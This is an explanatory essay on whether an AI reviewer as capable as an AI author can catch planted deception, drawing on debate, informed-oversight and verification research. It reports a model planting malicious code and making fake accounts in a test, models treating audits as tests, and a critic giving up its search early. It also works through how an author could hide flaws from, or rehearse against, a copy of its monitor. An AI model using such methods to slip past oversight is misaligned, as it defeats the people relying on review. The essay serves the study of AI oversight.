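# Can an equally capable AI critic detect deception it did not author?

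## The question and the terms it needs

AI-on-AI review means having one AI model check another's work. Developers took it up because models now produce code faster than people can read it. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes an automated reviewer that reads every pull request (a bundle of proposed changes to a codebase) at OpenAI. The reviewer uses the same underlying model as Codex, OpenAI's code-writing agent. Anthropic runs a team of reviewing agents on nearly every one of its own pull requests and leaves the approval to a person, according to its *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*. The practice extends beyond code. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes it as typical for one frontier agent to monitor another by reading its actions and its written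 reasoning.

Such reviewers plainly catch honest mistakes, but it is much less clear whether they can catch deliberate deception when they are no more capable than the author and only the author knows there is something to hide.

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, imagine an AI research agent that works in a sealed datacentre for twelve hours, does what would take people a week or two, and sends back something like a research paper. Suppose the agent has deliberately falsified one result to make a promising safety technique look worthless, and the company gives the paper to an equally capable model to review. The reviewer has no hint of where to look. The same problem arises in software when a reviewer has to find one back door in tens of thousands of lines of working code.

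Such authors already exist. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software maintainer and created fake accounts to press for its acceptance. AISI (2026), which ran the test, reported no real-world harm. Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, observes that current models still conceal their misbehaviour rather badly, and that recent incidents left plenty of evidence in logs and reasoning traces. This is reassuring about current models, but it doesn't show how well a critic would detect deception by a careful author.

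### Author, critic and judge

The author is the model that produces the work under review; technical papers also call it the "policy", "generator" or "prover". The critic is the model that looks for flaws or deception in that work. The judge, usually a person or a weaker model, decides after hearing from the critic, the author or both. At Anthropic the judge is the engineer who approves the pull request. The same agent can be both critic and judge. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a separate agent approves or denies a coding agent's attempts to act outside its sandbox.

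*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) treats deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone else in order to bring about some outcome. This definition excludes a model that is merely wrong, and even one that states a known falsehood with no intent to deceive. It also excludes a stick insect, whose body fools predators without the insect intending to. A poker player who bluffs does deceive in this sense, because the player acts on what the opponent will come to believe and would act differently against an opponent with different beliefs. Telling these two kinds of behaviour apart in a language model is difficult enough that Smith and colleagues doubt whether researchers yet have the labelled examples they need.

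A deceptive author puts a flaw where it expects no one to look, while an honest error is not placed to avoid detection. Anthropic gives the example of a one-line change to a production service that looked routine but would have broken the service's authentication. The automated reviewer flagged it, and the engineer said afterwards that they would not have caught it alone. Review is good at catching flaws like this, which are easy to miss but obvious once someone points them out. But nobody had chosen that line to get past the reviewer, so catch rates on honest bugs may not predict catch rates on planted ones. Planted flaws could also be easier to catch in one respect, because they have to serve the author's purpose, which limits where the author can put them.

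### Deceptive outputs and deceptive dispositions

Detecting a deceptive output means finding something wrong with existing work, while detecting a deceptive disposition means finding something wrong with a model whose work so far is all good. People often confuse the two. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* distinguishes them as monitoring a model's behaviour during use and auditing it for concerning propensities before deployment.

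Good behaviour can fit more than one goal even without deception. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) gives a toy example in which pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and nothing else turns it on. A model whose goal is to light the lamp and a model whose goal is to press the button will both press it as often as they can, so their outputs can't be used to tell them apart.

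Deceptive alignment is the hostile version, in which a model behaves well under supervision because doing so serves other goals that it means to pursue later. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* illustrates this with a robot on a small grid. The developers want the robot to go to corner A, but its own goal is to reach corner B. It will make five runs, and training can alter it only after each of the first two. If it goes to B during training, the developers' procedure changes its goal to A, and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A on both training runs, its goal stays the same and it can go to B on the remaining three. A robot that knows all this will go to A during training, because it then reaches B three times instead of once.

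The example depends on three conditions. The model must have a goal that extends past the next round of training. It must understand that training is selecting it for some objective and have some idea what that objective is. It must also expect the threat of modification to end.

The robot's first two runs contain no flaws, so even a perfect critic would report none, and more skill at finding flaws would not help.

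Test results from real models have a milder form of this problem. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines Anthropic's published assessment of its model Mythos 5.2. In 43% of audit transcripts, Anthropic's readings of the model's internal states showed it treating the situation as a test and letting that shape a substantive choice, up from 36% for the earlier Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how far this changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The 43% figure makes clean test results weaker evidence of how the model behaves elsewhere, but it does not prove deceptive alignment, since a model may act differently in a test for harmless reasons.

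How much the distinction matters depends on the stakes. A deceptively aligned model must eventually do something bad to achieve its goals, and a critic of outputs can detect the deception then. Buhl and colleagues base their case on a setting where a few bad decisions can do only limited damage before retraining. A critic that catches most bad outputs might be enough in that setting. If one bad output would be a catastrophe, the critic may not be able to detect the deception until it is too late.

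### What "equally capable" can mean

An equally capable critic may have the same weights as the author, the same measured skill or the same computing budget. A critic can easily match the author on one of these but not another.

A critic with the same weights as the author is a copy of it, so it has learned everything the author learned in training, including any bad habits. In a talk on the OpenAI reviewer, Trębacz warns that because author and reviewer are parts of one model, the author might avoid the reviewer's checks by default, without planning to.

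Two models have the same measured skill when they score alike on some test, but their abilities can still differ. One may be better at cryptography and the other at databases. Most coding tests also measure how well a model writes code, which doesn't necessarily predict how well it reviews code.

A computing budget is the amount of processing a model may use on a task, often counted in tokens, the fragments of text it reads and writes. A copy can have a far smaller budget than the author had. Trębacz and colleagues ran their reviewer at a range of budgets, starting from a small fraction of what the code's author used.

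The author and the critic do not have equal information on any of these readings. A copy of the author starts with an empty context. Unless someone tells it, it does not know what the author planned, which sources the author read, which experiments the author ran and discarded, or why a particular line of code is there. Trębacz says some context is always missing even in ordinary code review, because the reviewer does not know the developer's intentions and often lacks the full environment, so it has to guess. This missing information is the root of the informed oversight problem, which is how to reward an agent correctly when it may have noticed things its overseer has not. Arbital's *Informed oversight* describes how the problem can arise even when the overseer is smarter than the agent.

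The evidence available to a critic depends on the kind of work. A critic with the whole codebase has access to any back door in it, however well disguised. But a falsified experiment may leave no trace in the paper if the only evidence is a run that the author deleted. Developers can give the critic more evidence by sharing logs and reasoning traces, though Rein advises treating those as untrusted input too when the author may be an adversary.

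### The debate game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed the game that much of the later work builds on. Two agents see a question and each gives an answer, possibly the same one. The agents then take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the winner. The game is zero-sum, so each agent gains only what the other loses.

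"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska, and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until one side has nothing left that could change the judge's mind. The judge never sees every consideration for and against both places. One line of attack and reply stands in for all of them, because each debater has picked the strongest point it could find against the other.

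The approach rests on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues say that whether this is true in any particular setting is an empirical question. If it is, they hope that the best strategy for both agents is to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. The judge can then treat one debater's failure to refute an argument as reliable proof of the other's position, a rule stated in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). The rule fails for obfuscated arguments, which are false arguments whose error neither side can locate.

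Irving and colleagues compare debate with the board game Go. A novice cannot tell whether a move by AlphaZero, a superhuman Go program, is any good. But the novice can ask a second copy of AlphaZero for the best countermove, then ask for a reply to that, and so on to the end of the game, and count the score. The second copy is exactly as capable as the first, and it works well as a critic. Unlike most critics of software or research, it can also see everything relevant to what it is judging, because the whole position is visible on the board.

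The same condition holds in the one experiment that Irving and colleagues report. Two debating programs saw an image of a handwritten digit that the judge, a small neural network, could not see. One debater argued for the true digit, and the other had to commit in advance to a false one. They took turns revealing single pixels, which they could not lie about. The judge was right 59.4% of the time with six random pixels and 88.9% of the time with six pixels chosen in debate, so the honest debater had a clear advantage. But the two debaters had the same information, and only the judge had less. Irving and colleagues acknowledge the limit this implies, giving the example that nobody can usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if no one ever reveals the coin.

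Computing power can also give one debater an advantage. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out that the original theory let the honest debater simulate an exponential number of steps, which soon becomes too many for any real computer. In their protocols, the honest debater can win with a polynomial number of steps, which grows far more slowly, even against a dishonest debater that uses exponentially many.

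Irving and colleagues designed debate as a way of training models. After training, the agent can answer without an opponent, and the hope is that it has learned to be honest. A company that reviews code written by a finished model instead wants the critic to catch any deception by an author whose motives, good or bad, are already in place.

A debater can also win honestly while pursuing a hidden objective. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) analyses a form of debate in which one side must report a long series of probabilities, each accurate to within a tolerance. That debater can pass the judge information on a matter that is not under debate by reporting slightly high or low. The total information passed can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, even though every report stays within the tolerance, the debater still wins and the verdict is still correct.

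### The two arguments

Both of the following arguments concern deceptive outputs, since a deceptive disposition with a clean record gives a critic nothing to find.

For the critic:

- C1. The author must make all of the work pass inspection, while the critic needs only one real flaw.
- C2. Finding a flaw in finished work takes no more skill or computing than hiding it there.
- C3. A weaker judge can confirm a flaw once the critic points to it.
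- C4. The critic searches as hard as it can and reports what it finds.
- So an equally capable critic will usually expose a deceptive author.

For the author:

- A1. The author knows its plan, its sources and its intermediate steps, while the critic has only the finished work and whatever records come with it.
- A2. The author chooses where the flaw goes, and can predict where a critic much like itself will look.
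- A3. Some false work contains no flaw that either side can locate.
- A4. When the critic finds nothing, the judge cannot tell sound work from a flaw that the critic missed.
- So a deceptive author will often get past an equally capable critic.

C1 and A1 can both be true of the same codebase, because the critic may have the easier task and still lack the one fact it needs. The direct conflict is over C2, and A2 is the main reason to doubt it. But the critic can also predict the author. If it is a copy of the author, it can work out where it would have put a back door and start there. An author that expects this can choose its hiding place at random, but that means giving up the best one.

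## Whether finding a flaw is easier than hiding one

The usual argument for the critic is that some work is much easier to check than to do. A Sudoku can take an hour to solve and a minute to check. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives that example and also notes that a website like Instagram takes a team of engineers years to write, but people can quickly tell whether it works. If checking is generally this much easier than making, a critic as capable as the author has more ability than it needs to check the author's work.

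The argument needs care because some flaws are hidden from users. A visitor to Wei's website can see that the photos load, but not whether the login page also sends passwords to a stranger. C2, the premise that finding a flaw takes no more skill or computing than hiding it, is about hidden flaws like this one.

### Easy to check, hard to solve

The number 8,633 is the product of two primes. Finding them by trying 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on takes 24 divisions, because the smaller one, 89, is the twenty-fourth prime. Confirming that 89 × 97 is the answer takes one multiplication. Every two digits added to the number make the range of possible divisors ten times as long, while the multiplication gets only a little harder. Cleverer methods than trial division exist, but finding the primes is still much harder than checking them. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, writes that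 for the product of two 1,000-digit primes, checking takes a split second and finding the primes is practically impossible.

Such problems belong to a class called NP. A yes-or-no question is in NP if every "yes" has a short proof, or witness, that a computer can check quickly. More exactly, there must be a checking procedure V such that the answer for an input x is "yes" if and only if some witness w makes V(x, w) true. The length of w and the number of steps V takes may grow no faster than a fixed power of the length of x. For the question "Does 8,633 have a divisor between 2 and 90?", the witness is 89.

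The class P contains the questions that a computer can answer quickly without a witness. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ, which would mean that some witnesses are easy to check but no fast general method can find them. Nobody has proved this. Even a proof would concern the hardest cases of a problem, so a developer could not use it to judge how hard a particular codebase is to review.

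### Proving a flaw and proving there is none

Suppose x is the code of a login page and w is an input that might make it accept a wrong password. The procedure V runs the page on w and checks whether it does. "This code contains a flaw" then means that V returns true for at least one w. A critic that finds such an input can give it to the judge, who only has to try it. This is a good argument for C3, the premise that a weaker judge can confirm a flaw once the critic points to it. The alignment researcher Jan Leike similarly says in the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* that people are bad at finding all the bugs in a codebase, but much better at deciding whether something a model points out is a bug.

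"This code contains no flaw" means that every possible w makes V false. If the input is a password of 20 printable characters, there are more than 10³⁹ to try. A critic that has tried a million and found nothing has no short proof to give the judge. Questions like this belong to a class called co-NP, in which "no" answers have short proofs. A commenter on John Wentworth's *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* gives the example of a plan that should contain no hidden message. Someone who is shown the plan can't easily verify that no message is there, even when there is none.

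A short proof can sometimes show that something is absent. For example, mathematicians have fast tests that prove a number is prime without trying every possible divisor. But those tests rely on theory about prime numbers, and there is no comparable theory for proving that a research paper contains no falsified result.

Another commenter on Wentworth's essay imagines people repeatedly asking an AI critic to point out a problem and then fixing it. They may fix many real problems this way, but they still have no reason to trust the critic when it reports that everything is fine.

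The argument also has a gap before the judge gets involved, because the critic must first find a witness. Checking a witness is easy, but finding one is a generation task. In the factoring example, the judge does the one multiplication and the critic does the twenty-four divisions. Whoever planted the flaw does neither, because they had the witness from the start, and cryptography offers ways to make the critic's search far longer. The theory of NP therefore supports C3 and leaves C2 open.

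### The dispute over evaluation

Leike's *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) argues that evaluating work is generally easier than producing it. He points out that spectators can tell who is winning a match they could never play in, buyers can compare phones they could never build, and employers can judge staff without redoing their work. Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, wanted AI systems to do most alignment research while people focused on judging the results. If evaluation is easier, he argues, people with AI assistance have an advantage over an AI of similar ability.

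His most quantitative example is NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Writing a paper for it takes perhaps 1,000 hours or more, and four reviews take about 12 hours in total. Two separate committees still agreed on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time, but they would have agreed 62.5% of the time if each had accepted a quarter of the papers at random. Agreement also doesn't show that the committees were right, since both could believe the same falsified result.

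Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the debate proposal, states the position more strongly in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). Responding to Eliezer Yudkowsky's claim that people could not verify an AI's contributions to alignment research, he writes that in practical research and development, verification is "much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". He mostly lists his disagreements without arguing for them, so this is more a report of experience than a demonstration.

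Wentworth, another alignment researcher, objects that people who think about P and NP have picked problems whose solutions are easy to check by definition. As a counterexample, he notes that writing a program that eventually halts is trivial, but no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it halts.

Several replies to Wentworth point out that the counterexample is weaker than it looks, because it compares making one easy program with checking every program anyone could write. The easy programs are also easy to check, since a program with no loops or recursive calls clearly halts. One reply suggests a better example, making a number that is the product of exactly two primes. The maker picks 89 and 97 and multiplies them, while a checker who sees only 8,633 has to factor it. The number is the same as before, but now the maker has the easy job because only the maker knows the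 factors.

Another reply is that the checker can reject hard cases instead of settling them. Someone who asks for a program that halts, and receives one whose behaviour is unclear, can send it back and ask for a clearer one. This is a useful rule for reviewing AI work because it makes the author responsible for being understood. It catches any deception that depends on obscurity, but not a flaw in code that looks clear. A commenter on Wentworth's *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024) distinguishes work that leaves a reviewer unsure, which the reviewer can reject, from work that the reviewer wrongly feels sure about. The commenter expects a good reviewer to meet the second, dangerous kind only rarely. That may be true when colleagues want their code understood, but a deceptive author would be trying to produce the dangerous kind.

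Leike anticipates much of this in his essay and cautions that inputs built to mislead may be a lot harder to evaluate than ordinary ones. For example, he notes that a malicious author can plant a back door in a model by controlling only the random numbers used in training. An evaluator who doesn't know this is possible will read the training code and miss it. He also considers code that a reviewer dare not run because it might break out of its sandbox. He writes that rewriting such code from scratch could be easier than finding a hidden flaw in it. He cites Rice's theorem, by which no procedure can decide, for every program, any non-trivial question about what the program does.

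The best-known optimist and the best-known sceptic disagree less about deliberate deception than their titles suggest. They mostly disagree about how much effort it takes to check work compared with making it, whereas C2 also involves the effort of hiding a flaw in work that already exists. Hiding one can take seconds, as when someone changes "less than" to "less than or equal to" in a finished program. A reviewer might spend a hundredth of the time the author spent on the program and still spend a thousand times what the author spent on the flaw. One reply to Wentworth defends the view that verification is easier, but still notes that an attacker can concentrate on one place while a defender has to cover the whole surface.

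How much this matters depends on how often the critic needs to succeed. In the discussion of Wentworth's first essay, one side says that hardly anyone would feel competent to review papers if missing an error carried a death sentence. The other side answers that nobody would then be competent to write papers either, and that delegating work to AI requires only a meaningful chance of catching fraud. A meaningful chance is enough when an author that is caught loses more than it could gain. Wentworth's 2024 essay concerns cases where it isn't enough. He argues that a single property can block safe delegation if people's survival depends on it and they can't verify it, and he lists strategic deception as one candidate. A commenter replies that strategic deception covers many behaviours, some of which people can detect, and that studying the simple ones could help them find the others.

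### A flaw that two years of review missed

The digital signature scheme HAWK provides a real test of how hard a flaw can be to find and how easy to confirm. Digital signatures let a computer verify that a message or website is authentic. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) explains that an international team designed HAWK to withstand attacks from future quantum computers. It was a candidate for a US standard and had passed two rounds of expert review over two years. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, then found a much faster attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. The researcher had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in lattices, the mathematical objects HAWK relies on.

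The attack uses a symmetry in HAWK's lattice. Earlier work had proved that an attacker who could find such a symmetry efficiently could exploit it, so reviewers knew what one possible flaw would look like, but not whether an attacker could find the symmetry efficiently. For HAWK-256, a small version of the scheme, the attack reduces the expected work of recovering a key from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions remain impractical to attack.

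All this was easy to confirm. In *Some notes about Anthropic's new results*, the cryptographer Matthew Green (2026) explains that the attack code runs in a few hours against a weakened version of HAWK that its designers had provided as a challenge, so anyone can run it and check whether it recovers the key. Green also notes that the attack extends well-known tools and needs no fundamentally new mathematics. The reviewers apparently had the ideas they needed but had not developed them far enough.

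This is encouraging for critics with a lot of computing power. It is less encouraging for anyone relying on a review that found no flaws, since many skilled people had studied HAWK for two years and missed a flaw that nobody had tried to hide. The HAWK case also doesn't test a critic against an equally capable author, because a model found the flaw in a design made by people.

During the search, several agents running the same model worked on the problem together. One considered the key idea and rejected it as infeasible, and another then found a way to make it work. Two critics with the same weights can therefore reach opposite verdicts on the same idea. A developer learns more when a critic finds no flaw in several runs than when it finds none in a single run, though repetition won't help with a flaw that every copy overlooks.

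In Anthropic's other main result from the same work, a critic gave up early. The researchers asked Claude to improve on the best attacks against shortened versions of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. At first it declined to look seriously, reporting that "it found nothing because there's nothing easy to find". A researcher told it that models tend to assume the problem is impossible and don't try. After more prompting of this kind, it found an attack on a seven-round version that was 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best. The full cipher has at least ten rounds and is unaffected. Premise C4, that the critic searches as hard as it can, failed at first because the model expected to find nothing, not because it had a bad motive. A critic reviewing work from a normally reliable author might well expect the same.

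The AES attack was also harder to check than to find. Claude devised it in about a week, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. Nobody can run the attack, because it takes about 2⁸⁹ operations, so they had to follow the analysis on paper. The researchers were not cryptographers and Claude had produced about a billion tokens, so these times don't fairly compare a finder and a checker of equal ability. Another of Claude's attacks, on a 13-round version of a cipher called LEA, was much easier to check. It runs in under an hour on a desktop computer, and a checker only has to pick a random key and see whether the attack recovers it. Both attacks came from the same model in the same field, and the difference in how hard they were to check came almost entirely from whether the checker could run them.

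### Proofs that a weak checker can accept

Mathematicians can make even a claim about every possible case easy to check by requiring its author to supply a proof. If the author writes it in a language such as Lean, a small program can check each step against fixed rules of logic. The program needs no insight into the subject, so it can be far weaker than the author. It can accept a proof that no person could have found, and it rejects one with a gap, however persuasive the accompanying explanation. The author's private knowledge and intentions don't affect whether the stated theorem is true.

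Green observes that many exciting recent AI results in mathematics either come with a proof of this kind or consist of a simple counterexample that anyone can compute with. In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 disproved the Jacobian conjecture with a counterexample. The conjecture covered all polynomial maps of a certain kind, so one exception was enough to disprove it.

The checker guarantees only the theorem as the author wrote it. Green warns that proofs about cryptographic attacks are highly sensitive to how the statement is formulated, and that checking the formulation often takes a human expert. A deceptive author could exploit a flawed statement. Suppose a developer asks for a sorting program with a proof that its output is always in ascending order, but forgets to require that the output contain the same items as the input. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies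 that statement, and the checker will accept the proof.

A critic reviewing a machine-checked proof can skip the thousands of lines of proof and read only the statement and its definitions. These leave the author much less room to hide a flaw, and a critic as capable as the author has a good chance of finding one there. But few tasks come with a complete statement of what is required. A commenter on Wentworth's 2024 essay argues that telling a formal verification tool exactly what a piece of software should do can take as much work as writing the software. The commenter also gives the example of a biology paper on inflammation after surgery. A reader can look for incompetently invented data or misused statistics, but can't establish from the paper alone that the result is correct. If the author omitted or invented observations, a proof checker can't supply the real ones.

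### Measuring the gap

Researchers have tried to measure how much better models are at checking answers than at producing them. An older measure, described in CeSIA's *Debate*, compares a model's ability to generate good answers with its ability to recognise poor ones. *Mind the Gap* (Song et al., 2024) defines the idea formally. Let J(f) be the average quality of the answers that a model f produces. A verifier g, which may be the same model, scores those answers, and a rule discards the low-scoring ones or gives them less weight. Let J(f, g) be the average quality after this step. The generation–verification gap is J(f, g) − J(f), the improvement from checking.

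They found that a relative version of the gap grows with the amount of computing used to train the model. They found almost no gap on factual questions, which makes sense because a model that doesn't know a date won't recognise the right one. The gap is negative if the verifier prefers worse answers to better ones.

The simplest case shows what decides the sign. Suppose a share p of the work is sound, and the critic passes sound work with probability a and flawed work with probability b. After the critic has discarded what it rejects, the sound share is pa / (pa + (1 − p)b). Subtracting p gives

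gap = p(1 − p)(a − b) / (pa + (1 − p)b).

The gap is positive when the critic passes sound work more often than flawed work, zero when it passes both equally often, and negative when it passes flawed work more often. Green's experience suggests that a negative gap is a practical worry. He finds that models are good at producing real results but much better at producing misleading ones that look real.

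### When the author chooses the flaw

The quantity b is an average over the flaws that happen to occur, but a deceptive author can choose flaws that the critic misses more often than average. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 pieces of work, 800 are sound and 200 contain honest errors, split equally among ten kinds. The critic misses nine of the kinds 5% of the time and the tenth 95% of the time. It also passes 95% of sound work. It therefore lets through 760 sound pieces and 28 flawed ones, which raises the share of sound work from 80% to 96%. A developer who measured this would conclude that the critic catches 86% of flaws.

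Now suppose an author plants all 200 flaws and makes them all the tenth kind. The critic passes 190 of them along with the same 760 sound pieces, so the share of sound work is 80% both before and after review. The gap has fallen from 16 percentage points to zero, although the critic is no worse.

The author in this example has to know which kind of flaw the critic misses. If it can run a copy of the critic, it could find out by rehearsing: it picks a kind of flaw at random, tries it on the copy, and starts again if the copy catches it. About 68% of the flaws that survive one rehearsal are of the tenth kind. A flaw that survives one rehearsal gets past the real critic about 66% of the time, compared with 14% for a flaw picked at random, and one that survives two gets past it about 93% of the time. The calculation assumes that the copy and the real critic have the same weaknesses and that flaws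 of the tenth kind would serve the author's purpose. A developer can try to make both assumptions false by keeping the author away from anything resembling the critic and by running extra checks where a flaw would do the most damage. To learn whether these measures work, the developer has to let an adversary choose the flaws and then count how many the critic catches.

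## What the author of a plan knows that an equal reviewer does not

An author that can rehearse against a copy of the critic has an advantage. But even an author that knows nothing about the critic knows what it did (premise A1). Paul Christiano turned this into a formal problem in a 2016 blog post, "The informed oversight problem".

In Christiano's set-up, an agent A, the author, receives a task x and produces some work y. An overseer B, who is both critic and judge, sees the task and the work and gives the work a score, B(x, y), which is B's estimate of its true value, U(x, y). The score is A's reward, so training pushes A towards work that B scores highly. Christiano wants A to make the true value as high as it can, but A will do that only if maximizing the score and maximizing the true value lead to the same work.

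They do lead to the same work if B knows everything that A knows and scores each piece at its best estimate of U. Then, for any work A might submit,

E[B(x, y) | what A knows] = E[U(x, y) | what A knows],

where E stands for an expected value. This is a standard rule of probability. B may be wrong about a particular piece of work, but A can't tell in which direction, because B has already used every clue that A has. The work that A expects to score best is therefore also the work that A believes to be best.

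B can be smarter than A and still lack some of this knowledge. Once A has noticed something that B hasn't, A may be able to predict that B will score a piece of work too highly, and training will reward A for submitting that piece.

A reviewer that is a copy of the author lacks only what the author learned while working on the task. The author's transcript would supply most of that information if it were complete and honest, but a model can use information that it never writes down. A different model with the same measured skill also lacks anything that only the author learned in training.

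### Copied essays and secret strings

Christiano's main example is plagiarism. In William Saunders's retelling in *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, A has to write an original critical essay and may use a library for research. The library is so large that B can look at only a small fraction of the books when it scores the essay. If A copies a chapter, it knows which book the chapter came from, but B would have to find that book among all the others.

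B can't fix this by being suspicious of essays in general. Suppose B gives a plain original essay 6 out of 10, and a polished essay deserves 9 if A wrote it and 0 if A copied it. If B believes that 1% of polished essays are copies, its fair score for one is 8.91, so an author that can only write plain essays gets a higher score by copying. Copying stops raising its score only when B believes that a third of polished essays are copies, because two thirds of 9 is 6. At that point, a polished original essay also gets 6, so an author that can write one gains nothing by doing so.

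Christiano also gives a simplified model that measures effort only by the number of queries to an oracle O, a function that returns a random-looking string for every input. Both agents can query it. A cheating author picks a secret string z, appends the task x twice, and submits the oracle's answer, O(zxx), which takes one query. B sees x and the answer, and has to find z to show that the author cheated. If z is 40 bits long, there are about 1.1 trillion possibilities, so even with a million queries B has less than a one-in-a-million chance of finding it.

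Premise C2, that finding a flaw takes no more skill or computation than hiding it, is false in this model. Greater intelligence doesn't help B either, because the oracle's answers have no pattern to exploit. Most work has no hiding place this good. In an essay, for example, a random string would look odd. But some legitimate work contains a lot of data that looks random, such as encryption keys, compressed files and the weights of a neural network.

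### When an honest author can show its working

When an overseer can't check the work alone, asking the author for help is sometimes enough. In one of Arbital's examples, A solves a Sudoku that has many solutions and hands over only part of the grid. A's entries are good if they belong to at least one solution. B is the better player and can find solutions of its own, but most of them disagree with A's entries, so B can't use them to tell whether those entries are good and can ask A for the rest of the grid instead.

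The same remedy works for an example with SHA-256, a function that is easy to compute but that nobody knows how to reverse. In this example, a good string is one that A made by applying SHA-256 to 111 followed by some digits x. B can't recognise a good string by looking at it, but A can reveal x, and B can then compute the function once and compare the result with the string.

Arbital then changes the requirement so that a good string is one that does not come from 111 and a short x. An honest author picks a string at random. A dishonest author picks a secret x and computes the string from it, and B can't tell the two strings apart. Asking the author for x doesn't help, because an honest author has none and a dishonest author won't reveal it. As with the claim that code contains no flaw, there is a short proof when the work is bad but none when it is good.

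B therefore has to treat honest and dishonest work alike. Arbital illustrates this with cat pictures that should contain no hidden messages. If B can't detect the messages, it has to give every picture the same score, so A gains nothing by leaving them out.

Arbital suggests that B could require A to generate its string in a provably random way, but doubts this would help with very different problems. It also suggests letting B see A's thought processes. That would give B the information it lacks, but B would need to understand something about how A's mind works.

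### A hundred ways to fool a camera

A person can deceive an equally intelligent observer without using a function that nobody can reverse. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes someone who operates a vault's security system and tries to fool such an observer, who sees the operator's actions and the video from the vault's camera. If the camera has a hundred software vulnerabilities that a person could think of, the operator might think of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and build a plan around number 9. The observer might think of numbers 12, 90 and 17, find no sign that anyone has used them, and conclude that nobody tampered with the camera.

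The observer would have understood the plan if the operator had explained it. But the operator could use any of the hundred ideas, while the observer had to think of number 9. Needing to find only one real flaw (premise C1) helps the critic less than it seems to when the work contains only one.

The example gives no probabilities, so suppose each reviewer considers three of the hundred vulnerabilities at random and always recognises the right one if it is among them. A single reviewer then catches the tampering 3% of the time. The chance that at least one of n independent reviewers catches it is 1 − 0.97ⁿ, so it takes 23 reviewers to reach about 50% and 99 to reach about 95%.

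Much of that effort is wasted because reviewers who don't coordinate keep checking the same ideas. If they had a list of all hundred vulnerabilities and divided it up, 34 of them could check everything. Christiano and colleagues similarly imagine an observer who goes through all hundred systematically and recognises number 9 on reaching it. A developer who keeps a list of known tricks and makes the critic work through it can remove much of the author's advantage.

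But this only works if the list of possible vulnerabilities is short. With 10,000, it would take about 2,300 independent reviewers to reach 50%. Christiano and colleagues note that the number of possible considerations is usually exponentially large. They give the example of an operator who writes some text and encrypts it. An identical observer would take exponentially long to work out the text.

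Reviewers don't actually think independently. Some vulnerabilities are obvious and occur to many people, and a copy of the author is especially likely to think of what the author thought of. This helps the critic if the author carelessly uses the first vulnerability that occurs to it. Suppose ten of the vulnerabilities are obvious, and a reviewer considers each of them with probability 21%. The other ninety are obscure, and a reviewer considers each with probability 1%, so reviewers still consider three vulnerabilities on average. If the author is also 21 times as likely to think of a given obvious vulnerability first as a given obscure one, it will use an obvious one 70% of the time. A single reviewer then catches it 15% of the time, five times as often as before.

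A careful author would use an obscure idea instead, and the chance falls to 1%.

| Situation | Caught by one reviewer | Reviewers needed for 50% | Reviewers needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ideas are equally likely to occur to anyone | 3% | 23 | 99 |
| Some ideas are obvious, and the author uses its first idea | 15% | 6 | 179 |
| Some ideas are obvious, and the author avoids them | 1% | 69 | 299 |

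Even against the careless author, catching 95% of tampering takes 179 reviewers, because the author uses an obscure idea 30% of the time. A developer who saw six reviewers catch half of all tampering might wrongly expect a few dozen to catch nearly all of it.

An author can find an obscure vulnerability by asking itself for ideas many times and using one that comes up only once. If the critic is a copy, it can do the same and check the rare ideas first. Once both can list all hundred ideas, and all are equally useful to the author, the author does best to choose one at random. The critic's chance of finding it by checking three then returns to 3%. To lower that chance, the author needs an idea that the critic won't come up with even when it tries to think of unlikely ones. Such ideas may exist even when the critic is a copy, since two agents running the same model reached opposite verdicts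 on the key idea in the HAWK attack.

### Seeds that nobody could explain

Private knowledge can also hurt an honest author, because outsiders may have no way to confirm that the author is honest. In 2000, the US standards agency NIST published a set of elliptic curves, mathematical objects that computers use to make and check digital signatures. Each curve came with a number called a seed. Anyone could run the seed through a hash function, which is hard to reverse, and confirm that the result matched the curve. But the seeds came from the US National Security Agency (NSA) without explanation, as Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) recounts.

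The hash function stopped the NSA from choosing a curve and working backwards to a seed, but the NSA could still have tried one seed after another until it got a curve with a weakness that only it knew about. People had reason to worry about this because, as Cook (2026) points out in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*, the NSA did put a back door in a random number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG.

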